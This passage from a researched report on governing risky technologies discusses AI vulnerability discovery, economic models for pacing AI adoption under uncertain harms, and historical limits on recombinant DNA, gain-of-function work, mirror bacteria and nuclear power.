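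The true number of fixes is higher because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. In September the company's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger listed 202, a difference that Garrity could not explain.

The ledger also leaves out the code that partners own, which contained most of the flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than the ledger lists for all of its projects over seven months. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, while many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers. Nobody outside the project has counted how many of the partners' 129,000 flaws have been fixed.

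Some of the reports also wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, received 45 in the autumn. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as minor, according to Poireault. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% serious or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. AI can also write patches, but they sometimes introduce new flaws, so someone still has to review them.

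By late September, attackers had exploited only two of the 300 published vulnerabilities that Garrity credited to Anthropic or the project. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the head start worked. Defenders may have patched the dangerous flaws in time, or attackers may never have been interested in exploiting the others. A published patch can even help attackers for a while, because it reveals the flaw before every user has installed the fix.

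The lead was therefore long enough for organisations that could repair their own software quickly, but too short for much of the open-source code they also rely on. A longer delay would have helped volunteer maintainers only if they had time to use it. Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million for use of the model, which mostly finds more flaws, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, which can help people fix them.

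## How fast to proceed while the harms are still unknown

The organisations that got early access to Mythos Preview knew what kind of attack they had to prevent. But people often have to decide how fast to adopt a technology before they know whether it does serious harm. Much of the argument is then about who must produce the evidence. Under the default assumption, critics must show that a technology is dangerous. The precautionary principle moves some or all of the burden of proof to the people who want to use the technology.

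### Precaution and proaction

At a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments accepted a weak version of the precautionary principle. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Marine and Coastal Biodiversity* reproduces the text. The United States had already taken this kind of precaution in 1978, when it banned most CFC sprays years before anyone found a hole in the ozone layer.

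The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in the late 1990s, is much stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, sets no cost test, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a principle this strong rules out every option, including caution. It "bans what it simultaneously requires", as Holbrook and Briggle (2013) quote him in *Knowing and acting*. Long drug trials, for example, protect patients from unsafe medicines but delay effective ones, so fast and slow approval both threaten health.

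Defenders can reply by limiting the principle to threats of ruin. Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argued in 2014 that the burden of proof should shift only when harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. Many people may die because a drug is delayed, but society survives to approve the next one. Read applies the idea to the 2008 financial crisis in the University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take*. Banks and regulators knew about risky mortgage lending and tolerated it, and he would have made the sellers of exotic financial products show that they were safe. The limit answers Sunstein's drug example, but people still have to agree on which threats of ruin are credible. Most biologists do not expect genetically modified crops, Taleb and Read's main example, to cause ruin.

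Max More, the founder of Extropianism, proposed an opposite to the precautionary principle in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). He puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions and tells them to count lost benefits as fully as direct harms. He would consider restrictions only if the possible harm is severe and significantly likely, and he prefers compensation and repair to prohibition. He argues that strict precaution would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. He also thinks people learn by acting, so a ban denies them the experience they need to judge a technology well.

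The main weakness of More's rule is that evidence of harm may not exist until a technology is in wide use. He gives proven threats priority over hypothetical ones, and immediate threats over distant ones. In 1925 the slow lead poisoning that Yandell Henderson predicted was both hypothetical and distant. More also ranks irreversible harms above temporary ones and, in the same sentence, certain threats above uncertain ones, but he does not explain how to handle the hardest case, a threat that is both irreversible and uncertain.

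Holbrook and Briggle think the two principles differ only in degree. Max More does not want people to act in total ignorance, and supporters of precaution do not demand complete knowledge. People can also use either principle to justify a decision they have already made. With fracking (breaking up rock underground to release gas), an environmentalist most fears polluted water and an investor most fears a poor return, so each can claim to be taking precautions. It is more useful to ask what people would learn and what they would lose by waiting.

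### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", a passage that *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes. By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. A ban on leaded petrol in 1925 would have deprived a few companies of a new product. When Clair Patterson published his measurements in 1965, almost every car and filling station in America depended on leaded petrol.

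The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a new machine may do harm in a familiar way. Regulators can estimate the pollution from a new kind of engine if they know what it burns, even if they cannot predict who will drive it. Harms are much harder to foresee when they work through a mechanism that nobody has discovered yet, as with CFCs and ozone, or depend on how people react, as with smartphones and social media. Regulators usually have to catch up with a technology that is already in use, which is good enough only if the damage does not suddenly become irreversible.

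Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite Collingridge's dilemma often neglect his own answer to it. He wanted societies to choose technologies that are cheap to correct, rather than count on better forecasts. Such technologies have low fixed costs, short building times and many small units instead of a few huge ones. If demand for electricity turns out lower than expected, a country that has been adding small generators can stop, while one that has half-built a giant power station loses most of the money. Choosing small generators does mean giving up some economies of scale.

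This is good advice about investments, but it does less to prevent physical harm. A can of hairspray containing CFCs is small, cheap and easy to replace, yet the CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. People may be able to stop using a technology easily and still be unable to undo the harm it has done.

### What a year's wait is worth

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of yielding a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 80. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1, so it looks worthwhile.

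Now suppose a year of study would show whether the technology is harmful, and people discount value by 10% a year. If they wait, they will adopt it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 10) = 8.1. Adopting now is worth 1, so the option value is 7.1. Waiting reduces an expected gain of 9 by a tenth but avoids an expected loss of 8. They should be willing to wait as long as 20 years for the answer, since even then waiting is worth slightly more than adopting now.

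The study doesn't have to be very good. If it had only a 50% chance of detecting a harmful technology, waiting would still be worth 4.5. Even a 2% chance would justify waiting a year, because delaying a bet worth 1 reduces its value by only 0.1.

The answer changes if people can reverse the harm, or if they can discover it only by using the technology. In the table, "reversible" means people notice the harm and stop it after losing 8 instead of 80.

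| Harm | What reveals it | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | A year of study | 1 | 8.1 |
| Irreversible | Only use | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reversible | A year of study | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Reversible | Only use | 8.2 | 7.4 |

Waiting is better only in the first row. If the harm is reversible, starting at once is better unless people would lose more than 9 before they could stop. If the harm can be discovered only through use, people who wait a year face the same gamble as before and have lost a year.

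A small trial can recover most of the option value in the second row. If using the technology in 5% of places for a year reveals whether it is harmful, and any loss stays in those places, the trial and the later decision are together worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 8.1, or about 7.7. But if the harm could spread beyond the trial and cause the full loss of 80, as an engineered virus might, the plan is worth only about 0.1, because the trial then has all the danger of full adoption and fewer of the benefits.

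### Why the best path is gradual

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology that every industry could use and that keeps improving. In its model, people learn about the risk over time, whereas in Jones's models of AI they know it from the start.

The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have a disastrous use. If it does, every industry using it suffers damage each year in proportion to how powerful it has become, and some of those industries cannot switch back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and if there is going to be one, it takes 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

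An industry should adopt the technology once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from possibly being unable to abandon it later. The industries where a disaster would do the least damage reach that point first and the most dangerous ones last, so adoption should be gradual. It also tends to speed up, because once the probability of disaster is low, each further halving roughly doubles the damage worth risking, and more industries qualify.

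Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would cost an industry between one and five times its output, and that half of the industries using the new technology could not switch back to the old one. They also assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new technology should then take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

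A better technology should spread more slowly, odd as that seems, for two reasons. First, a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. For example, at a discount rate of 4% a year, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount (1/(0.04 − 0.026)), and one that grows by 3.8% a year has a present value of 500 times that amount. Second, fast growth puts most of the benefits in the distant future, where a delay of a few years now hardly affects them.

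By the paper's formula, the first industries should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because it soon outperforms what they already have. The faster technology takes longer only to spread into the more dangerous industries.

The result also reverses if the yearly damage from a disaster is smaller than what the new technology produces. Faster improvement is then a reason to adopt it sooner. The figure of almost 60 years depends on a growth rate very close to the discount rate. As the two rates converge, the multiple of 500 rises without limit and the best level of adoption falls to zero, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the dates.

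Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy, and so adopt the technology before industries that could use it safely. A separate tax for each industry could correct both problems, but the government would need to know the likely damage in each one. A uniform tax can delay adoption but cannot change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk industries adopt freely and the others must wait until a set date.

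### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn as much about the danger if nobody uses the technology as if everybody does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows that their advice depends on it. He studies the alternative, learning by doing, in which the chance of detecting a harm rises with the number of users. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, concludes that unless people are very worried, a pause makes sense only if they can learn about the harms during it.

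The effect is strongest when people can stop using the technology. Suppose the gain of 10 and the loss of 80 are now yearly amounts, and the chance of harm is 15%. The first year of full use loses 3.5 on average. But people learn from that year whether the technology is safe, and they continue only if it is, so the second year is worth 0.9 × 0.85 × 10 = 7.65. The two years together are worth about 4. Over two years, trying the technology is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below about 19%. If people learned nothing from using it, the limit would be 11%.

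If people cannot stop using a technology, Gans recommends adopting it in only some places at first. In his model, at a 10% chance of harm, people who expected to learn nothing from early use would adopt the technology everywhere. If they can learn, they should start with about 57% of places and expand if no harm appears. At a 12% chance, the technology would not be worth adopting without learning, but with learning they should still start with about 45%.

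Those shares are so large because Gans assumes that use in 5% of places has only a 5% chance of revealing the harm. A well-designed trial can do much better. Pfizer tested its Covid-19 vaccine on about 44,000 people before hundreds of millions took it, and the trial showed clearly that the vaccine worked. Small trials are good at finding common harms but often miss rare ones. The rare blood clots that AstraZeneca's vaccine caused came to light only after millions of people had received it.

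Gans adds that laboratory tests can miss how people adapt. An AI system may demotivate students at first because it makes their work harder to assess, then help them later as a personal tutor. A short test would detect only the first effect. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a test but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

The history of lead and CFCs suggests that learning by doing can fail. Molina and Rowland predicted the danger of CFCs from chemistry, not from wider use, and the spread of leaded petrol made its effects harder to study because it left few unexposed people for comparison. In Gans's model, more use always reveals more about a technology's harms, but when a harm is slow and subtle, we may learn more from a gradual rollout that leaves some people unexposed than from a fast one. Learning by doing also doesn't help if the first harm is an existential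 catastrophe.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company chooses in each period how far to develop or deploy a technology, and it can never go back to a lower level. The technology is either good or bad for society. People may learn which by scaling it up, by letting time pass, or only by doing both, as with a side effect that appears after years of heavy use.

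The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it escapes some of the harm or receives a disproportionate share of the gains. The regulator can tax, subsidise or limit the technology, or combine these measures, but it does not know exactly what the company knows or wants.

An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far the technology may go by each date. Below the cap, the company moves freely and pays nothing. The regulator raises the cap as evidence of safety comes in and leaves it unchanged if the evidence is bad. In the earlier example, it might allow the technology in 5% of places for a year, then everywhere if no harm appeared. To set the cap, the regulator works out how far it would take the technology by each date if it were running the technology itself, using only what it knows.

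The regulator judges each policy by its result under the least favourable combination of what the company might know and how much extra appetite for risk it might have. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in Theorem 1 that no policy has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit.

The proof has two parts. First, no policy can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator would get by running the technology itself, because the company may know nothing that the regulator does not. Second, the speed limit guarantees an outcome at least that good. If the company goes right up to the cap, the outcome is the one the regulator would have chosen. If it stays below the cap, it has seen a reason for caution, and a reason strong enough to slow a company that likes risk is more than strong enough for society. For example, suppose the company counts only half of a loss of 80. It will give up a gain of 10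 only if the chance of harm is above 20%, whereas society would want it to stop at 11%.

Theorem 2 is about whether the regulator will stick to the policy. A regulator might threaten a tax and later find that another rule would serve it better, and a company that foresaw this would ignore the threat. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. They prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best worst case. Other policies with an equally good worst case use the same cap but add payments below it, and the regulator would eventually want to change those payments.

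The results still hold if people can make a bad technology safe over time, for instance by developing a vaccine or improving AI safety, but find this harder once it is widely used. In that case, going slowly gives people time to fix the technology as well as to learn about it. Several AI companies have given this reason for their pledges to slow down.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show what form a limit should take, but not how strict it should be. A regulator that thinks a technology is probably safe might set a cap so high that no company ever reaches it. The guarantee rests on the regulator's own estimate of the danger, so it is worth little if that estimate is badly wrong. A policy with the best worst case may also do worse on average than a well-chosen tax if the regulator knows the company well.

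The case for caution depends on the harm being irreversible. In the table, waiting lost its advantage once people could stop the harm early, and a cap on such a technology would mostly delay its benefits. The regulator must also be able to see how far the company has gone and punish breaches heavily enough that none is worthwhile. It can count driverless taxis on public roads fairly easily, but it may struggle to learn how capable software has become inside a company's offices.

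Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the company is at least as eager as society to take the risk. This may not always be true, since Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep only a small share of the gains from their innovations. A company that expected to keep 2% of the gains but pay for 5% of the harm through lawsuits would be too cautious, and a speed limit could not make it go faster.

The two economists leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. That is some evidence for learning by doing, but a short record of safety is weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

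Finally, the model includes only one company, so it leaves out rivals that could continue outside the regulator's reach. How much such rivals matter depends on where the harm falls. While Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide, the United States learned of the danger from other countries' use of the drug and suffered little of the harm. A country that held back from using CFCs while others went ahead would have given up their benefits and still lost its ozone.

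## What happened when societies restricted research and technology

Rivals outside a regulator's reach are also the usual reason people give for thinking that nobody can hold a technology back. They argue that if an invention brings money or military power, someone will build it, and a country that abstains only gives the advantage to someone less careful. Bostrom makes the milder claim that bans on commercially valuable technologies will probably fail in the end. One clear case in which people could have built something valuable and chose not to is enough to refute the strong claim. The milder one is harder to test, since any restriction now in force may still collapse. But a restriction that delays a technology by twenty years can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails.

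### Technologies that people passed up

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, published by AI Impacts, an organisation that mainly studies the future of AI, draws lessons from three case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger. One is about geoengineering, in particular spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This might cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion, yet no government has tried it. Climate scientists and campaigners have opposed even small outdoor experiments, and Harvard researchers gave up on one in 2024 after years of objections.

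Heninger also studied human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers in Britain didn't begin infecting volunteers with the virus until March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. His remaining case is nuclear power, which Italy banned and other countries made much more expensive.

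For its running list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts looked for cases in which worries about harm to other people seemed to have overcome a strong incentive to pursue a technology. Cases chosen because people held back can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it happens. Measuring how often would require a sample of tempting technologies picked before anyone knew how they would turn out. The list also includes candidates that nobody at the organisation has investigated, such as airships. Passengers deserted airships after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, but aeroplanes were about to make them obsolete anyway.

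AI Impacts itself raises a bigger doubt, which is whether those who held back could have collected the benefits. A cooler planet helps everyone, so no single country or company could have kept most of the gain from geoengineering. Pfizer would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier. The temptation that people resisted may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, which would have taken less restraint to pass up.

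The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a much longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). It includes weapons that scatter radioactive dust, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet computer network. He thinks such lists undercount restraint, because a weapon nobody built leaves few records and people later assume it would never have worked.

Some of Maas's examples look more like lack of interest than restriction. The United States spent about $1 billion on nuclear-powered aircraft before giving up in 1961, by which time long-range missiles could do the same job. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine. A simpler explanation is that batteries were heavy and soon ran flat, while the electric starter, introduced in 1912, meant petrol drivers no longer had to crank the engine by hand. He also cites a 250-year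 ban on firearms in Japan, but historians have found that Japanese villagers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals.

The strongest cases on the list are abandoned nuclear weapons programmes. By Maas's count, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 such programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all had capable engineers and dangerous neighbours, and everybody knew the bomb would work. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, and the other two stopped under American pressure. These cases refute the strong claim of inevitability, although South Korea gave up less than it seems, since it could still rely on American weapons for protection.

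### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a common gut bacterium. Other biologists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Their method of making this "recombinant DNA" was easy enough for many laboratories to use.

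In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have given them DNA from animal viruses. Nobody had evidence of harm, but Berg later wrote that scientists universally observed the pause.

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should follow the pause. They replaced it with a scale of precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory, and a few would remain off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American work, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

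The guidelines were binding only for scientists with federal funding, though companies generally followed them too. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing competitors to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and started again.

NIH began to relax the rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, as tests showed that the weakened bacteria survived poorly in the gut and no accident occurred. This gradual relaxation resembled Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. Human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982. The guidelines still exist, but in August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and has lighter requirements for low-risk research. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited public comments until October.

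Berg considered Asilomar a success because scientists kept the public's trust and their field flourished. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it and thought the dangers imaginary. The original fears were probably exaggerated, since scientists have done an enormous number of these experiments with few precautions since the rules loosened, with no known outbreak. The clean record under the strict rules is weaker evidence, because effective precautions could also explain it. Overestimating the danger did little harm, though, because the guidelines came less than two years after the letter and many experiments continued in the meantime.

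Other critics object that the organisers limited the agenda to accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of human beings. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but it was secretly building up a huge programme to develop them when it sent scientists to Asilomar. That programme later used genetic engineering. The pause restrained only people who wanted to publish their results, so it did not affect secret programmes like this one.

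### Gain-of-function research before the ban

The next big dispute in biology was about viruses already known to kill. In 2011 teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the common use of "gain of function" in policy debates to these two projects, which NIH had funded.

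Supporters of such work say it helps researchers learn which mutations to look for in wild viruses and design vaccines in advance. Critics fear an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the likely death toll to get 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year.

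Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam team, replied that an infection from his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Lipsitch and Inglesby based theirs on past infections in American high-security laboratories, while Fouchier accounted for the additional precautions in his own. His figure can be right only if unexpected failures, such as a worker breaking several rules at once, almost never lead to an infection that spreads. A rule for the whole field also has to allow for less careful laboratories.

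In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, though NIH later let ten resume. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, from the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes how an NIH committee helped decide which proposals the pause covered. The agency let work on hybrid coronaviruses in Wuhan continue because it judged that the pause did not cover it. Some of those hybrids later proved more harmful to mice with human genes. They were too distantly related to the virus that caused Covid-19 to have been its source, but the episode gave critics a reason to distrust a funder that judged its own projects.

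The pause ended in December 2017, when officials replaced it with reviews of individual projects. They sent only a handful for review. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, which pleased people on both sides. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave it an A minus. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins who worries about obstacles to useful research, said its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

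That policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The replacement took more than 14 months. In June 2025, NIH announced that it would end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries and suspend it everywhere else.

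### The American funding ban of July 2026

The policy that the United States Government (2026) released on 28 July goes further than a pause. It bans federal funding for work on a biological agent that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of these results:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
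- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent, such as the influenza virus of 1918

A single independent body must review research that might lead to one of these results but is not clearly banned. Its experts in fields such as microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement check that each project stays outside the ban. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, argues that funders will no longer be able to judge their own projects, which addresses the complaint about Wuhan.

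Scientists who find that their work may have broken the rules must stop it immediately and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that violate the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy has two large gaps. It cannot ban privately funded research, because such a ban would probably require an act of Congress. Institutions that take federal money must still report this work. The policy also allows purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless foreign entities on a government list take part. A scientist with a federal grant may therefore design a more dangerous virus on a computer but not build it, so the policy does not address the hazard in the information itself.

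Critics mainly object that the policy's wording is too vague. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, as saying its effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thinks the government intends to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases. She adds that scientists often run experiments because they cannot predict the results. A cautious university may therefore avoid any research that might later look like a violation.

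The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) expects the ban to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told reporters the government should instead pay for safer facilities and training. Supporters can answer that the policy leaves room for essential medicines and vaccines and allows faster reviews in an emergency, though how much room depends on decisions the review body has yet to make.

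The projects already on hold give Gronvall's fear some support. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, says there are 40 and about half involve tuberculosis. That disease spreads slowly, and antibiotics usually cure it. Some experiments on it could be dangerous, for instance if they made the bacterium resistant to the drugs that still work. But tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying useful work on it could lead to more deaths. Other suspended projects study antibodies and do not use live pathogens.

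Those projects must wait until the review body exists and agencies have explained how they will apply the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set a 120-day deadline for that guidance, which fell on 17 November if counted from the date on the policy or 25 November if counted from its release. NIH does not appear to have published the guidance by early December. Another passage allows agencies 180 days, which would give them until January 2027.

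### Mirror bacteria

A footnote in the same policy contains what seems to be the first national funding ban on a kind of organism that nobody has made. Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

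Such a bacterium might be very hard to stop. The immune system recognises many microbes by the shape of their molecules and cuts their proteins into pieces, and both steps work poorly on mirror-image proteins. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria could not digest it. It would have trouble using many ordinary nutrients for the same reason, but some, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, and engineers could also enable it to live on ordinary sugar.

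In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. They thought that making one was at least a decade away and would require a large investment. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed that the danger was small, and asked funders not to support such work. They wanted research on individual mirror-image molecules to continue, because the body breaks these down slowly, so they could make long-lasting drugs.

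People took the warning seriously partly because some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, received American government money for this work in 2019 but later gave it up. Several funders have since said they will not support attempts to make mirror bacteria. The American ban goes further because it binds every federal agency, but it does not stop privately funded work.

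Some scientists consider a ban premature. Ting Zhu, a biologist in Hangzhou whose laboratory makes large mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror cell is still very far off and that the debate should not hold up research on mirror molecules. This objection is strongest for work on a mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for assembling proteins. A mirror ribosome would make mirror-image drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

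Mirror cells are still a long way off, which is also a reason to act now. A ban on the finished organism gives up little while nobody can make one and no company depends on it. The warning rests on theory and on experiments with single molecules, as Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs did at first. Testing it by releasing a live mirror bacterium would risk the harm it describes. Whether to restrict the mirror ribosome is a harder decision, because that ban would give up something useful.

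### What restricting nuclear power cost

A ban on mirror bacteria gives up almost nothing today, but limits on nuclear power have caused many deaths because countries burned coal and gas instead. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and gas about 3, mostly from air pollution. The figure for nuclear power is 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal kills about 200 people a year, and replacing it with gas kills about 24.

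Estimates of how many deaths resulted from restricting nuclear power depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha calculated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima was causing about 1,100 additional deaths a year. AI Impacts estimates that restrictions on nuclear power cause between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths a year. In "Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates" (2017), Peter Lang estimated up to 540,000 deaths in 2015 alone and up to 9.5 million in total.

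Lang's figures are so much higher because he assumed that reactors would have kept getting cheaper as companies built more of them, as they did until the late 1960s. If that trend had continued for another 45 years, nuclear electricity might have cost a tenth of what it does and replaced all the world's coal power by 2015. Few technologies follow such a trend for so long, so his figures are better read as an upper limit. The German estimate is far more reliable because it concerns reactors that already existed.

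It is also unclear how much of the lost nuclear power was due to regulation. AI Impacts says that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. In a 2020 study of American plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety rules were only one of several causes of the rising cost. Much of the increase came from engineering and supervision, and from workers getting less done per hour.

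Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates hurt projects that took ten years to finish. American power companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and had stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But South Korea kept building similar designs and brought its costs down over several decades. Rising costs were therefore avoidable, and restrictions probably made them worse by leaving American builders with too little practice.

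This spending did make reactors somewhat safer. An international panel estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, and no Western reactor has had an accident that bad. By Ritchie's figures, though, 20 large coal plants kill as many people in a year. The comparison leaves out the hundreds of thousands of people who had to leave their homes, and the risk that civilian nuclear technology helps countries make bombs. Even so, a rule that makes reactors safer can increase deaths overall if it leads a country to burn more coal.

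### What made limits hold

The table compares four attempts to limit a technology.

| Limit | Who could do the work | What outsiders could see | What people used instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | A small number of laboratories | Published results | Safer experiments | Held |
| Phase-out of CFCs | A few large companies at first | Gas in the atmosphere | Other refrigerants | Held, with one major lapse |
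| Nuclear power | Large power companies | Building sites | Coal and gas | Held in some countries |
| Treaty against biological weapons, 1972 | Governments | Very little | Nuclear and other weapons | Soviet Union broke it |

The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and little need for biological weapons, but it built them because it could hide the work. Nuclear reactors are almost impossible to hide, and monitoring stations could also detect the illegal CFCs from eastern China by measuring the gas in the air.

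In every case where a restriction lasted, a substitute made the technology easier to give up, even when the substitute was worse. Germany could close its nuclear reactors without causing power shortages because it had coal. A country's willingness to give up a technology is therefore poor evidence that giving it up was wise.

Restricting research through its funding works best when few people can do the work and one body pays them. Gain-of-function research nearly met both conditions. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale estimated that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world did the most worrying kind, and NIH funded most of the handful in the United States, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). But a funder can't control research that other countries pay for, and it loses influence as the work gets cheaper and private donors or companies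 can afford it.

The same conditions can keep a bad limit in place. AI Impacts points out that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but seldom for rejecting something good. NIH was unusual in having strong reasons to avoid both mistakes, since it regulated recombinant DNA research and also wanted that research to succeed. This may be one reason it relaxed its rules within a few years, while nuclear regulators mostly added to theirs. The new American review body has no research programme of its own, so it won't have NIH's conflict of interest, but it may also be slower to notice when it is being too cautious.

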